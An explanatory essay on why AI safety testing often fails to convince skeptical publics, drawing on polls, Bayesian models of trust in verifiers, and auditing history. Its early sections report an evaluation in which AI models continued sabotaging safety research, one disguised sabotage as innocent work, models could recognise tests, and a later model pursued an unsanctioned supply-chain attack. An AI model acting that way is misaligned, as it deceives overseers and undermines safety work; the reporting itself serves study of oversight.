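# Why thorough verification often fails to persuade skeptical publics about AI safety

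## What a safety check establishes and what the public believes

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and government institutes and outside research groups run their own tests. Developers publish many of the results, partly to reassure the public, but much of the public remains uneasy. The same problem has a longer history with elections, vaccines and company accounts, where many people can disbelieve a check that was careful and reached the correct conclusion. Some of that doubt is sensible, because the check was weak or the people running it had a stake in the result, but some would persist whatever the evidence. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a given check establishes and, separately, what people believe about it.

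### A test for sabotage

In April 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute described tests of four AI models made by Anthropic, an American developer, in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. AI companies now use their own models as research assistants, including for research on the safety of later models. An assistant that sabotaged this work could make future systems more dangerous without anyone noticing. The institute wrote 297 scenarios in which a model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and carried out a whole task alone. AI graders then searched the transcripts for sabotage, and people reviewed the graders' work.

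In the main test, no model sabotaged anything of its own accord. A second test started each model partway through a task whose earlier steps, written by a different model, already showed an intent to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose earlier steps included reasoning about the sabotage, it presented the work as innocent in 65% of cases, while its written reasoning showed otherwise. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did this in 5% to 8% of such cases.

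The institute declined to conclude from this that the models would never undermine safety work in practice, for two reasons. When asked, all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from records of real use, so a model might have behaved well because it recognized a test. The scenarios also covered a limited range of situations. The institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, has since added an inquiry, dated 23 October 2026, into why a later model, Mythos 5, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on). That inquiry concerns a different model in a different kind of test, so it does not contradict the April finding, but it does suggest that the institute was right not to extend that finding beyond its tests.

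Outsiders could read a summary on a website and a longer paper with detailed transcripts. This is more than many checks offer, and enough for an expert to judge whether the method made sense. But two of the four models were pre-release snapshots, which the public could not test. Anyone who accepts the result is trusting that the institute ran and graded the scenarios as described, and that Anthropic released a model that behaves like the snapshot it provided. Most people saw none of this material and at best came across a sentence about it in the news.

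### Evaluation, audit, attestation

People use several words for checking interchangeably. *Verification*, the broadest, is any procedure for establishing whether a claim is true, such as the claim that an AI system is safe. The *verifier* carries out the procedure and reports the result. A *safety evaluation* is one or more tests of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. The sabotage study was an evaluation of tendencies.

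An *audit* is an examination of claims, records or systems against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. The sabotage study had no such standard. Its published summary names no rate of continued sabotage at which a model would fail, so a reader who wants to know whether 7% is acceptable has to decide alone. Formal standards for such tests are still some way off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute said that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, and that it hoped to help establish good practice which could later inform technical standards. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable systems of the moment.)

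An *attestation* goes further than a test report because a professional signs a statement that someone else's claim meets a stated standard, and so takes some responsibility for it. Nobody attested that Mythos Preview was safe. A news story saying that a model "passed safety testing" could describe any of these procedures, and readers can't tell from the phrase how much responsibility the verifier took.

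### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later work, disputed the common complaint that modern societies have too little trust. She argued that more trust is a poor goal in itself, since people who trust a swindler are worse off for it. *Trustworthiness* is whether a person or institution deserves to be believed, regardless of what people think. O'Neill wants people to believe those who are competent, honest and reliable and refuse to believe the rest, and she asks institutions to supply evidence that people can use to tell the difference.

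This distinction means that success can't be measured simply by how much the public believes safety checks. A skeptic who rejects a sound evaluation is mistaken, and so is a believer who accepts a worthless one. A publicity campaign that raised belief in every evaluation by the same amount would lead some people to accept sound evaluations they had rejected, but it would also lead more people to accept worthless ones.

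Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that the public cannot judge the trustworthiness of individual AI systems. People often do not know that they are dealing with AI, lack the expertise to assess it when they do, and encounter too many systems to assess each one. They also cannot easily opt out. On this account, people can instead trust or distrust the rules and enforcement around AI as a whole, much as a patient relies on a white coat and a hospital without looking into the doctor's training. That trust depends on visible signs that rule-breakers are punished and people with power are held accountable.

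If Knowles and Richards are right, a clean test result for one model will do little to raise public confidence where people think nobody is in charge of the industry. Their argument is theoretical and draws on the sociology of institutions. O'Neill's distinction still applies, because people can misjudge a regulatory system just as they can misjudge a model.

### Who does the checking

In 2026 most testing of frontier systems still begins with the developer, which runs its own evaluations and publishes them in a system card. Government institutes test next, the best known being Britain's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither institute's position is secure. In September, Anthropic did not give the British institute early access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps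 Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. In Washington, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny testing division that had no permanent leader, whose staff reported to the White House, and which had stopped publishing its research. Nonprofit evaluators such as California-based METR also test frontier models, generally by agreement with the developers, while some outsiders review only the documentation. Six AI companies have also promised internal controls and audits in a voluntary accord with President Trump, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

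Much of the evidence on when people believe a verifier comes from older fields, and it may not carry over to AI unchanged. In an election audit, officials compare the reported result with other records, usually by examining a sample of paper ballots by hand. The strictest kind, a risk-limiting audit, draws the ballots at random and caps the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. After a vaccine is in use, health agencies continue to monitor its safety by collecting adverse event reports, which record health problems that followed vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused them. Analysts look for problems that occur more often than expected by chance, then investigate the cause. In a company audit, an outside accounting firm examines financial statements against accounting standards and signs an opinion that gives reasonable assurance, but not a guarantee, that the statements contain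 no material misstatement.

### What the polls measure

Most Americans want outside checks on AI but distrust the leaders of the companies that build it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University poll of adults released on 30 September, found that 86% favored requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all and 29% who had "not so much". Another 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) described surveys on both sides of the Atlantic that also found distrust of technology executives.

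Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on a nationally representative Gallup survey from 2025 that asked who should test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release. Independent experts were chosen by 72% of adults, the government by 48%, and each company by 37%. These figures total well over 100%, so many people evidently wanted more than one tester. Those who accepted companies testing their own products may have done so only if someone else tested them too.

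Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June. It found that 89% favored requiring AI companies to submit their most powerful systems to independent outside reviewers before release, and 89% also wanted companies to disclose their safety test results. Support hardly differed between the parties. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters earlier in June, found that a majority preferred measures aimed at safe deployment to either a ban or no rules. According to Leodex's summary, *Anthropic Survey*, Anthropic's survey of the public found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 43% trusted independent experts, though making decisions about AI involves more than testing it.

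These numbers do not show that independent tests would settle the public's doubts. Someone who calls for a test because they distrust the developer may also distrust the tester, just as losing candidates who demand a recount do not always accept the result. To learn whether people believe evaluations, a pollster would have to describe a particular evaluation and its result, and then ask whether respondents thought the system was safe. None of the figures above comes from a question of that kind.

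One question in the Verasight survey, prompted by events in June 2026, comes fairly close. On 9 June Anthropic released a model called Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the US government, the AI Security Institute, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and that no tester had found a way to bypass them broadly. Three days after the release, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it shut out everyone. It said the order cited national security but gave no specifics. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department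 had sent the letter containing the order.

The order was lifted on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributed it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It added a filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and said CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

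Anyone who wanted to look past the quarrel could read the system card, but it runs to 319 pages. Even a regular reader of such documents, who reviewed it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on the forum LessWrong, admitted to skipping parts. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with earlier ones and with those of rival companies. It reported that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, and that the card disclosed declines in safety quietly, under a reassuring headline. Simula found similar faults at OpenAI and Google and rated Anthropic better than both on some kinds of disclosure.

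Verasight conducted its interviews while both models were offline. It asked whether people had more trust in the US government or in Anthropic to judge the model's safety. The government drew 30% and Anthropic 14%. Verasight's article, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), leads its discussion with that two-to-one margin, but a larger share, 56%, said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

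That 56% should also change how one reads the 89%. Verasight's question on independent review offered four answers, from strong support to strong opposition, and none for people without a view. The question about an actual model did offer such an answer, and more than half chose it. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, the family to which the model belongs. Some well-informed people may also have chosen that answer because they trusted neither the government nor Anthropic, and the question didn't list independent experts, the favorite testers in the Gallup survey.

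### Three audiences

"The skeptical public" includes people in different positions. The *uninformed* have not heard of the check, or know too little about it to hold a view, so a better evaluation won't affect them unless they hear about it. The *undecided* know roughly what the developer claims and who tested it but have not made up their minds, and a good or bad result could sway them. *Committed skeptics* have made up their minds and would discount a favorable result whoever reported it. They are a subset of skeptics, who include anyone who starts out doubting the claim or the people making it. Many other skeptics are still open to evidence.

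Existing polls sort people into these groups only roughly. When Verasight asked about companies' motives for proposing AI rules, 33% chose an answer that combined "I'm not sure" with not having enough information, so the poll can't separate the undecided from the uninformed. Another 43% said that the proposals mainly serve the companies, and 9% said that they mainly protect the public. People who suspect the companies' motives could still be open to a test that the companies do not control.

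The 45% in the Quinnipiac University Poll with no trust at all in AI company leaders is also a poor measure of how many people are committed skeptics. Someone can think an executive is a liar and still believe a laboratory that has nothing to gain by agreeing with the executive. It would be more useful to ask respondents what result, from what source, would change their minds. People who can name one, even a demanding one, are hard to persuade but still open to evidence.

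## How far a passed test should move a doubter

A skeptic who is open to evidence may still have good reason to be unimpressed by a passed test. How far the result should move them depends on how likely the system would have been to pass if it were unsafe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that an AI system is safe, which puts their odds on safety at 30 to 70. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, they should multiply those odds by the *likelihood ratio* of what they have just learned, which is the probability of learning it if the system is safe divided by the probability of learning it if the system is unsafe. A ratio of 1 changes nothing. A ratio of 10 changes the odds to 300 to 70, which raises the probability of safety from 30% to 81%.

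Doubters who hear that a test was passed learn only that a verifier reported a pass. The physicist E. T. Jaynes stressed this distinction in his textbook *Probability Theory*, in a passage that the blog post *converging and diverging views* (2009) quotes at length. His example was a claim of extrasensory perception. People who hear such a claim learn only that a researcher says someone performed an astonishing feat under proper controls, so they have to weigh the chance of error or deceit along with the claim itself.

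### A verifier who might always report a pass

The simplest way to do this weighing for a safety test is to assume two kinds of verifier. An honest one runs the test and reports the result, while the other kind reports a pass whatever happens. The skeptic believes the verifier is honest with probability *h*. Even an honest test fails a safe system with probability *a* and passes an unsafe one (a *false pass*) with probability *b*. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) analyzes much the same situation with a "strategic sender", who poses as truthful but always sends the favorable signal.

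If the system is safe, a pass can come from an honest verifier whose test worked, with probability h(1 − a), or from a dishonest one, with probability 1 − h. If the system is unsafe, a pass can come from an honest verifier whose test missed the problem, with probability hb, or again from a dishonest one. Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a pass:

[h(1 − a) + 1 − h] / [hb + 1 − h]

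The top of this fraction is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom can't fall below 1 − h, because a dishonest verifier passes unsafe systems too. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/(1 − h), however thorough the test is. For a skeptic who puts the chance of honesty at 60%, the maximum is 2.5.

The table follows a skeptic who starts at 30%, with an honest test that wrongly fails 5% of safe systems (a = 0.05).

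| Chance that the verifier is honest (h) | False pass rate of an honest test (b) | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 2.1 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 8.8 | 79% |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 80% |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 95 | 98% |

At h = 0.6, cutting the false pass rate to a tenth raises final belief only from about 47% to 51%, and even a flawless test would raise it to just 52%. Keeping the original test but raising trust to h = 0.9 gives 68%. The better test makes a large difference only when trust is high. It adds 11 points at h = 0.9, and 18 for someone who fully trusts the verifier, which brings them close to certainty. This is one way insiders and outsiders can reasonably disagree. The engineers who ran a test know they ran it honestly, so a better method should make them much more confident,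 while an outsider who can't be sure of that should barely change their mind.

Courts face a version of this problem whenever evidence reaches them through a witness. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, handles it with a "lie factor", which is the probability that a witness reports evidence that doesn't exist, divided by the probability that the witness reports evidence that does. In the two-verifier model, the lie factor is 1 − h, and the likelihood ratio can't exceed its reciprocal, 1/(1 − h).

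### More tests and more testers

This arithmetic applies even if nobody lies. It depends on the chance that the report is tied to the state of the system at all, and a hidden flaw in a test can break that link as thoroughly as fraud. If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, as the models in the AI Security Institute's sabotage study may have done, even an honest laboratory will report a pass every time. A skeptic can include that possibility in 1 − h along with dishonesty.

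Repeating a test does little about a flaw of this kind and can even make matters worse. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models this for police line-ups. At a fair line-up, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the initial probability of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that probability to 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because agreement among so many makes a biased line-up more likely. Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in the Talmud, which required a court to acquit a defendant if its judges unanimously voted to condemn.

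A spotless record can also make a verifier less convincing. Suppose a verifier with the same 60% chance of being honest runs several tests, whose errors are independent, and reports that the system passed them all. The skeptic's belief that the system is safe reaches 50% after two tests but falls to 40% after twenty, lower than after a single pass. An honest verifier running twenty tests on a safe system would mistakenly record at least one failure about 64% of the time, so a long unbroken run of passes increasingly suggests that the verifier always reports a pass.

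Adding a second verifier does far more good, provided that the two would not go wrong together. If two separately chosen verifiers, each with h = 0.6 and b = 0.10, both report a pass, each pass multiplies the skeptic's odds by 2.1, and belief rises to about 66%. That is nearly as much as a single verifier at h = 0.9 could achieve, and it may be easier to find another verifier than to make one much more trusted. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* sets a strict condition for the independence of partly reliable sources. Each source's report must depend only on the fact it concerns, not on any other fact or on what the other sources report. If one party picked both verifiers, and the second is honest only if the first is, two passes bring the skeptic to 50%, the same as if one verifier had run the test twice.

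### Good reports and bad reports

A failing report moves the skeptic much more than a passing one. In the model, a dishonest verifier never issues a failing report, so any failing report must come from an honest one. Its probability is ha if the system is safe and h(1 − b) if it is unsafe. Dividing the first by the second cancels h and leaves a/(1 − b). With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the ratio is 1 to 18, and the skeptic's belief in safety drops from 30% to about 2%, whether they had put the chance of honesty at 90% or at 10%.

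The two reports also have opposite effects on trust. Noor and Yang point out that a listener who is unsure of a source revises their trust in it along with their belief about its claim. Trust rises only if a truthful source was more likely than the alternative to give that report. In this model, a failure proves that the verifier is honest. A dishonest verifier would have reported a pass anyway, so a pass lowers the skeptic's estimate of honesty from 60% to 35%. Someone who began 90% sure that the system was safe would lower theirs only to 56%, because they expected an honest test to produce a pass. A pass therefore reduces trust in the verifier most among the people who most needed persuading.

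Over many tests, this suspicion makes an honest verifier's audience too pessimistic. Suppose an honest verifier tests many systems, 30% of which are safe, and the audience thinks there is a 60% chance that the verifier is honest. The audience gives failures full weight but discounts passes, so its average belief that a system is safe comes to about 18%. With full trust, the average would have stayed at the correct 30%. A more general result from Noor and Yang implies that this pessimism appears whatever the audience believed at the start.

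Long before, the psychologist Paul Slovic had found a similar asymmetry in his research on nuclear energy, where bad events lowered people's reported trust much more than good events raised it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic attributed conflicts over risk to technological and social changes that steadily destroy trust in a participatory democracy, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same asymmetry in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. But *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, found effects of people's prior trust in the industry as well as of the type of news.

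These findings fit the model only loosely. The surveys measured trust in the people who manage a hazard, and bad news lowers that trust. In the model, bad news lowers belief in the system but raises trust in the verifier who reported it. The model shows that a person can discount reassuring test results without any general prejudice against good news, but it can't by itself explain what Slovic found.

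### Results that stay in the drawer

A developer that chooses which results to publish can mislead the public even when every verifier is honest. Suppose it commissions five independent tests, each with a 10% false pass rate, and publishes one favorable result if it gets any. An unsafe system has a 41% chance of passing at least one test (1 − 0.9^5), and a safe system will almost certainly pass at least one. The likelihood ratio of the published pass is therefore only about 2.4, so a skeptic who knows how the developer chose it should raise their confidence that the system is safe from 30% to 51%. If the developer had instead commissioned one test and committed in advance to publishing the result either way, a pass would have raised the same skeptic's confidence to 80%.

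So a suspicion of selective publication can weaken the evidence from a passed test about as much as a 40% suspicion of dishonesty, even if the doubter trusts the verifier. A developer whose system really did well can avoid this loss by publishing every result. If all five results were published and all five were passes, the likelihood ratio would be above 77,000 on the same assumptions, and no reasonable doubt about this kind of testing would remain.

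Readers seldom know how many tests a developer ran, but they can often guess which tests it could have run. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) shows that, under some conditions, a further piece of weak evidence for a claim should make people believe it less, because stronger evidence would have been easy to get if the claim were true. Psychologists had already observed this "weak evidence effect" in experiments and explained it as an error of judgment. By the 2022 analysis, someone who asks why a wealthy developer has offered only an in-house test, when it could easily have paid for an outside one, may be reasoning correctly.

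### How two readers can move apart

In the model, a pass raises every listener's confidence, if only slightly. Yet two people can read the same report and change their beliefs in opposite directions. Psychologists call this belief polarization and have often treated it as irrational, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that it need not be. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they reach opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

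People can't diverge like this if they agree on exactly how the evidence bears on the question. They must already disagree about some third factor that affects what the evidence means, such as who is playing white. This may also explain the results of a 1991 study in which the psychologist Scott Plous gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power identical descriptions of a real breakdown that had been safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents surer that it was unsafe. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may expect breakdowns even in a safe plant and care whether the safeguards hold, while opponents may take any breakdown as a sign of an unsafe plant.

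AI developers publish news of this kind when they report that testers found a serious flaw and that the company has fixed it. Here the third factor could be how hard developers look for flaws. If they look hard, such a report is more likely for a safe system (say 60%) than for an unsafe one (30%), because developers more often miss something in an unsafe system. If they hardly look, a safe system will seldom produce such a report (10%), but an unsafe one has so many flaws that some will surface anyway (40%). Two readers can accept these four invented figures and still respond differently to the report. The first reader is 90% sure that developers look hard and starts out 60% confident that the system is safe. The second gives only a 10% chance that they look hard and starts out 30% confident. After reading the report, the first reader's confidence should rise to 73% and the second's should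 fall to 14%.

Whether people actually reason this way is harder to establish. Jern and colleagues said their explanations of the older studies were possible, not proven. They then ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed a patient with one of four invented diseases, grouped into two classes. Participants first saw how common each disease was and then got two contradictory test results. In one condition, Bayes' rule implied that they should become more certain of their first diagnosis, and in another that they should become less certain. Some participants also had to say which test was more likely to be right. Among these, 43% became more certain in the first condition, compared with 22% in a control group, and 63% became less certain in the second, compared with 39%. Without that prompt, the most common response in the first condition was to become less certain, the opposite of what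 Bayes' rule implied. The researchers called this qualified support. Participants also had no reason to care about the answer, since the diseases were invented, so the experiment can't settle how much emotion drives real disputes. *Rational Irrationality* applies the same type of model, fitted to experimental data, to the heated subject of climate change, looking for the factors that drive people apart.

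This defense of polarization has limits. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favors red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No background beliefs make that consistent with Bayes' rule. A skeptic whose belief in safety would fall whether a test was passed or failed violates the rule in the same way.

### Where the model can go wrong

There are signs that real listeners do something roughly like these calculations, though they don't carry them out. Noor and Yang note that people in experiments usually revise their beliefs less than Bayes' rule would require if they fully trusted the information, as one would expect if their trust were limited. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust what the experimenter had told them about their evidence. Other theories also predict such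 small revisions, so this is weak support for the model in particular.

The model also assumes that a dishonest verifier always wants a pass. Some people suspect the reverse. XYZ Homework's *Statistical Inference for Everyone* gives Jaynes's example of a man who announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Two listeners start 90% sure that the drug is safe. One thinks there was only a 1% chance of the announcement if the drug were safe, and drops to 8%. The other thinks the man was 99% likely to say it even if the drug were safe, and ends at 89.9%. Someone who believes that an AI safety group benefits from alarm will discount its failing reports as the second listener did. They ought to find a pass from such a group very persuasive. At h = 0.6, it would take a person from 30% to 80%. That prediction may fail where political loyalties are involved. In 2021, a review of Arizona's ballots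 confirmed the election result, but many of the doubters who had championed the review went on doubting.

The deepest difficulty is that people disagree about h. A developer and a skeptic can agree about every detail of a test, yet the developer may put the chance of honesty at 0.95 and the skeptic at 0.3. If both started at 30%, a pass should move the developer to 74% and the skeptic to 37%, and the model can't be used to determine which of them is right. h may also depend on the quality of the test. Noor and Yang acknowledge that people may judge a source partly by the procedure it announces, which their model rules out. If a demanding test makes the verifier look more serious, thoroughness could raise belief by more than the table shows.

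The chance that the verifier is honest, h, may also depend on whether the system is safe. Jaynes argued that a claim can push belief the wrong way when the listener thinks deception is more likely than the claim. A commenter on *converging and diverging views* objected that even a deceitful opponent is slightly more likely to assert something if it is true. The commenter is right in the two-verifier model, where a pass never lowers belief if h is the same for safe and unsafe systems. But if developers with something to hide seek out lenient verifiers, h might be 60% for a safe system and 20% for an unsafe one. A pass would then raise the skeptic's belief that the system is safe only from 30% to 34%. If h for an unsafe system were below about 3%, a pass would lower that belief. How much a pass should move a skeptic therefore depends partly on who selects and pays the verifier.

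## Who chooses and pays the verifier

A company hires and pays its own auditor. An auditor may come to depend so heavily on a client that it slants its reports in the client's favor, which is known as *capture*. A reader who suspects capture should put a low value on h, the chance that the verifier is honest. Company audits offer a record of decades of attempts by accountants and legislators to raise h.

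### How a company audit works

American securities law requires every listed company to publish annual accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. A committee of the board's independent directors picks the firm, and shareholders are usually asked to ratify the choice and almost always do. The company and the firm agree on a fee and sign an engagement letter that sets out the scope of the work. The audit team then decides where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and how large an error would matter to investors. It tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and asks management to correct any errors it finds. A partner then signs an opinion on the firm's behalf, and the company publishes it with the accounts.

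Auditors face most of the pressure after they test a company's accounts and before they sign their opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, will not normally accept accounts if the auditor reports that they break accounting rules. The company and its auditor therefore have to settle serious disagreements in private, before publication. Outsiders see a favorable opinion whether the auditor held firm or gave in.

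Repeat business gives an auditor a reason to give way to a client. Linda DeAngelo explained why in *Auditor Independence, 'Low Balling', and Disclosure Regulation* (1981). An auditor spends heavily in the first year on learning how a new client works, and may even bid below cost to win the contract, expecting to earn the money back later. In an invented example, the client then brings in a surplus of $1 million a year and would otherwise stay for ten years, so dismissal would cost the auditor about $10 million. If refusing to sign carries a 50% chance of dismissal, the expected cost of refusing is $5 million. A 1% chance of being caught would outweigh that only if getting caught cost more than $500 million. DeAngelo argued in a companion paper, *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), that large firms should be more honest because a firm with thousands of clients can lose them all if it is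 caught favoring one.

An auditor that also does consulting work for a client loses even more money if the client dismisses it. Researchers disagree about whether this biases audits. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for non-audit work showed more signs of managing their reported profits. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no link between such fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might go out of business.

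An auditor can also be biased without knowing it. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in five short cases. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for another company doing business with it. The first group was on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though they had no real client to lose and nobody was paying them for a favorable answer. If merely imagining a client can bias auditors, a skeptic can doubt an auditor's judgment without accusing anyone of lying.

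### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, a few weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, had approved the accounts each year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

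Enron used a network of partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. A committee of Enron's board reported in 2002 that its auditor, Andersen, had collected $5.7 million for advice connected with deals with some of these partnerships, on top of its normal audit fees. Andersen was therefore auditing transactions it had been paid to advise on.

Some people at Andersen saw the danger. In February 2001, a group of partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and they decided to do so. An internal email, made public during later investigations, recorded their view that fees could reach $100 million a year. The following month, Andersen took Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

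The Andersen staff who dealt with Enron had far more at stake than the firm as a whole. Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which should have protected investors if DeAngelo's argument about size held. But Enron was the main client of the lead partner, David Duncan, and one of the most important clients of the Houston office. One team within a verifier can depend heavily on a client that provides little of the whole organization's revenue.

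Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

The scandal's effect on trust in Andersen's other audits is less clear. Chaney and Philipich (2002), in *Shredded Reputation*, found that the share prices of Andersen's other clients fell in the days after it admitted the shredding, especially those of the Houston office's clients. That would suggest that investors had begun to doubt accounts they had previously accepted. But Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) re-examined the episode and attributed much of the fall to other news, including bad news for the energy companies that made up much of the Houston office's business.

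### What Congress changed in 2002

Before Enron, the large accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Deloitte had given Andersen's audit practice a clean review shortly before the collapse. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 replaced this arrangement with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), funded by a levy on public companies and brokers. The act moved the hiring of auditors from executives to the company's independent audit committee. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. It also required auditors of larger companies to attest to their clients' internal financial controls.

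Congress left companies paying for their own audits. A listed company can still replace an auditor it finds too demanding, although it must disclose the change and any serious disagreement that preceded it.

Audits seem to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies in the years around the reform, and that these firms had generally done poorer work than those that stayed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated profits less through accounting judgments but more through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or discounting goods to bring sales forward. Auditors have no grounds to object to such decisions. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the research and concluded that the quality of financial reporting appeared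 to have risen, but that the evidence that the act was the cause was weak.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) comes close to measuring belief. It relies on the fact that PCAOB inspections began to affect different companies' audits at different times. Once the inspections applied, share prices moved more in response to unexpected profits or losses, as they should if investors trusted the reported numbers more. So outsiders can come to believe a check more when somebody inspects the checker. But these outsiders were investors, who had money at stake and a professional interest in knowing who inspects whom, and the general public has neither.

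Inspection can be corrupted too. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty, in part because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. They went back over those audits before the inspectors arrived, so the inspections measured how KPMG audited when it knew someone would look. A safety test has the same problem when the AI model recognizes that it is being tested.

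Oversight of American auditors is now loosening. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC, but the measure failed in the Senate. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has since announced a revamp of the inspection program, according to Cohn's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). In June the board proposed dropping a 2024 rule requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026).

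The six largest audit firms did better in their latest inspection reports (Cohn, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, 2026). If the inspections change, later results will be hard to compare with these, and investors will find it hard to tell whether auditing has improved or inspections have become more lenient.

### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on what happens when the inspected party no longer chooses or pays the verifier comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, the plant hires a private auditor to measure its emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment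 with 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. The auditor received a fixed fee from a common pool, high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly. Technical staff from engineering colleges later repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these checks.

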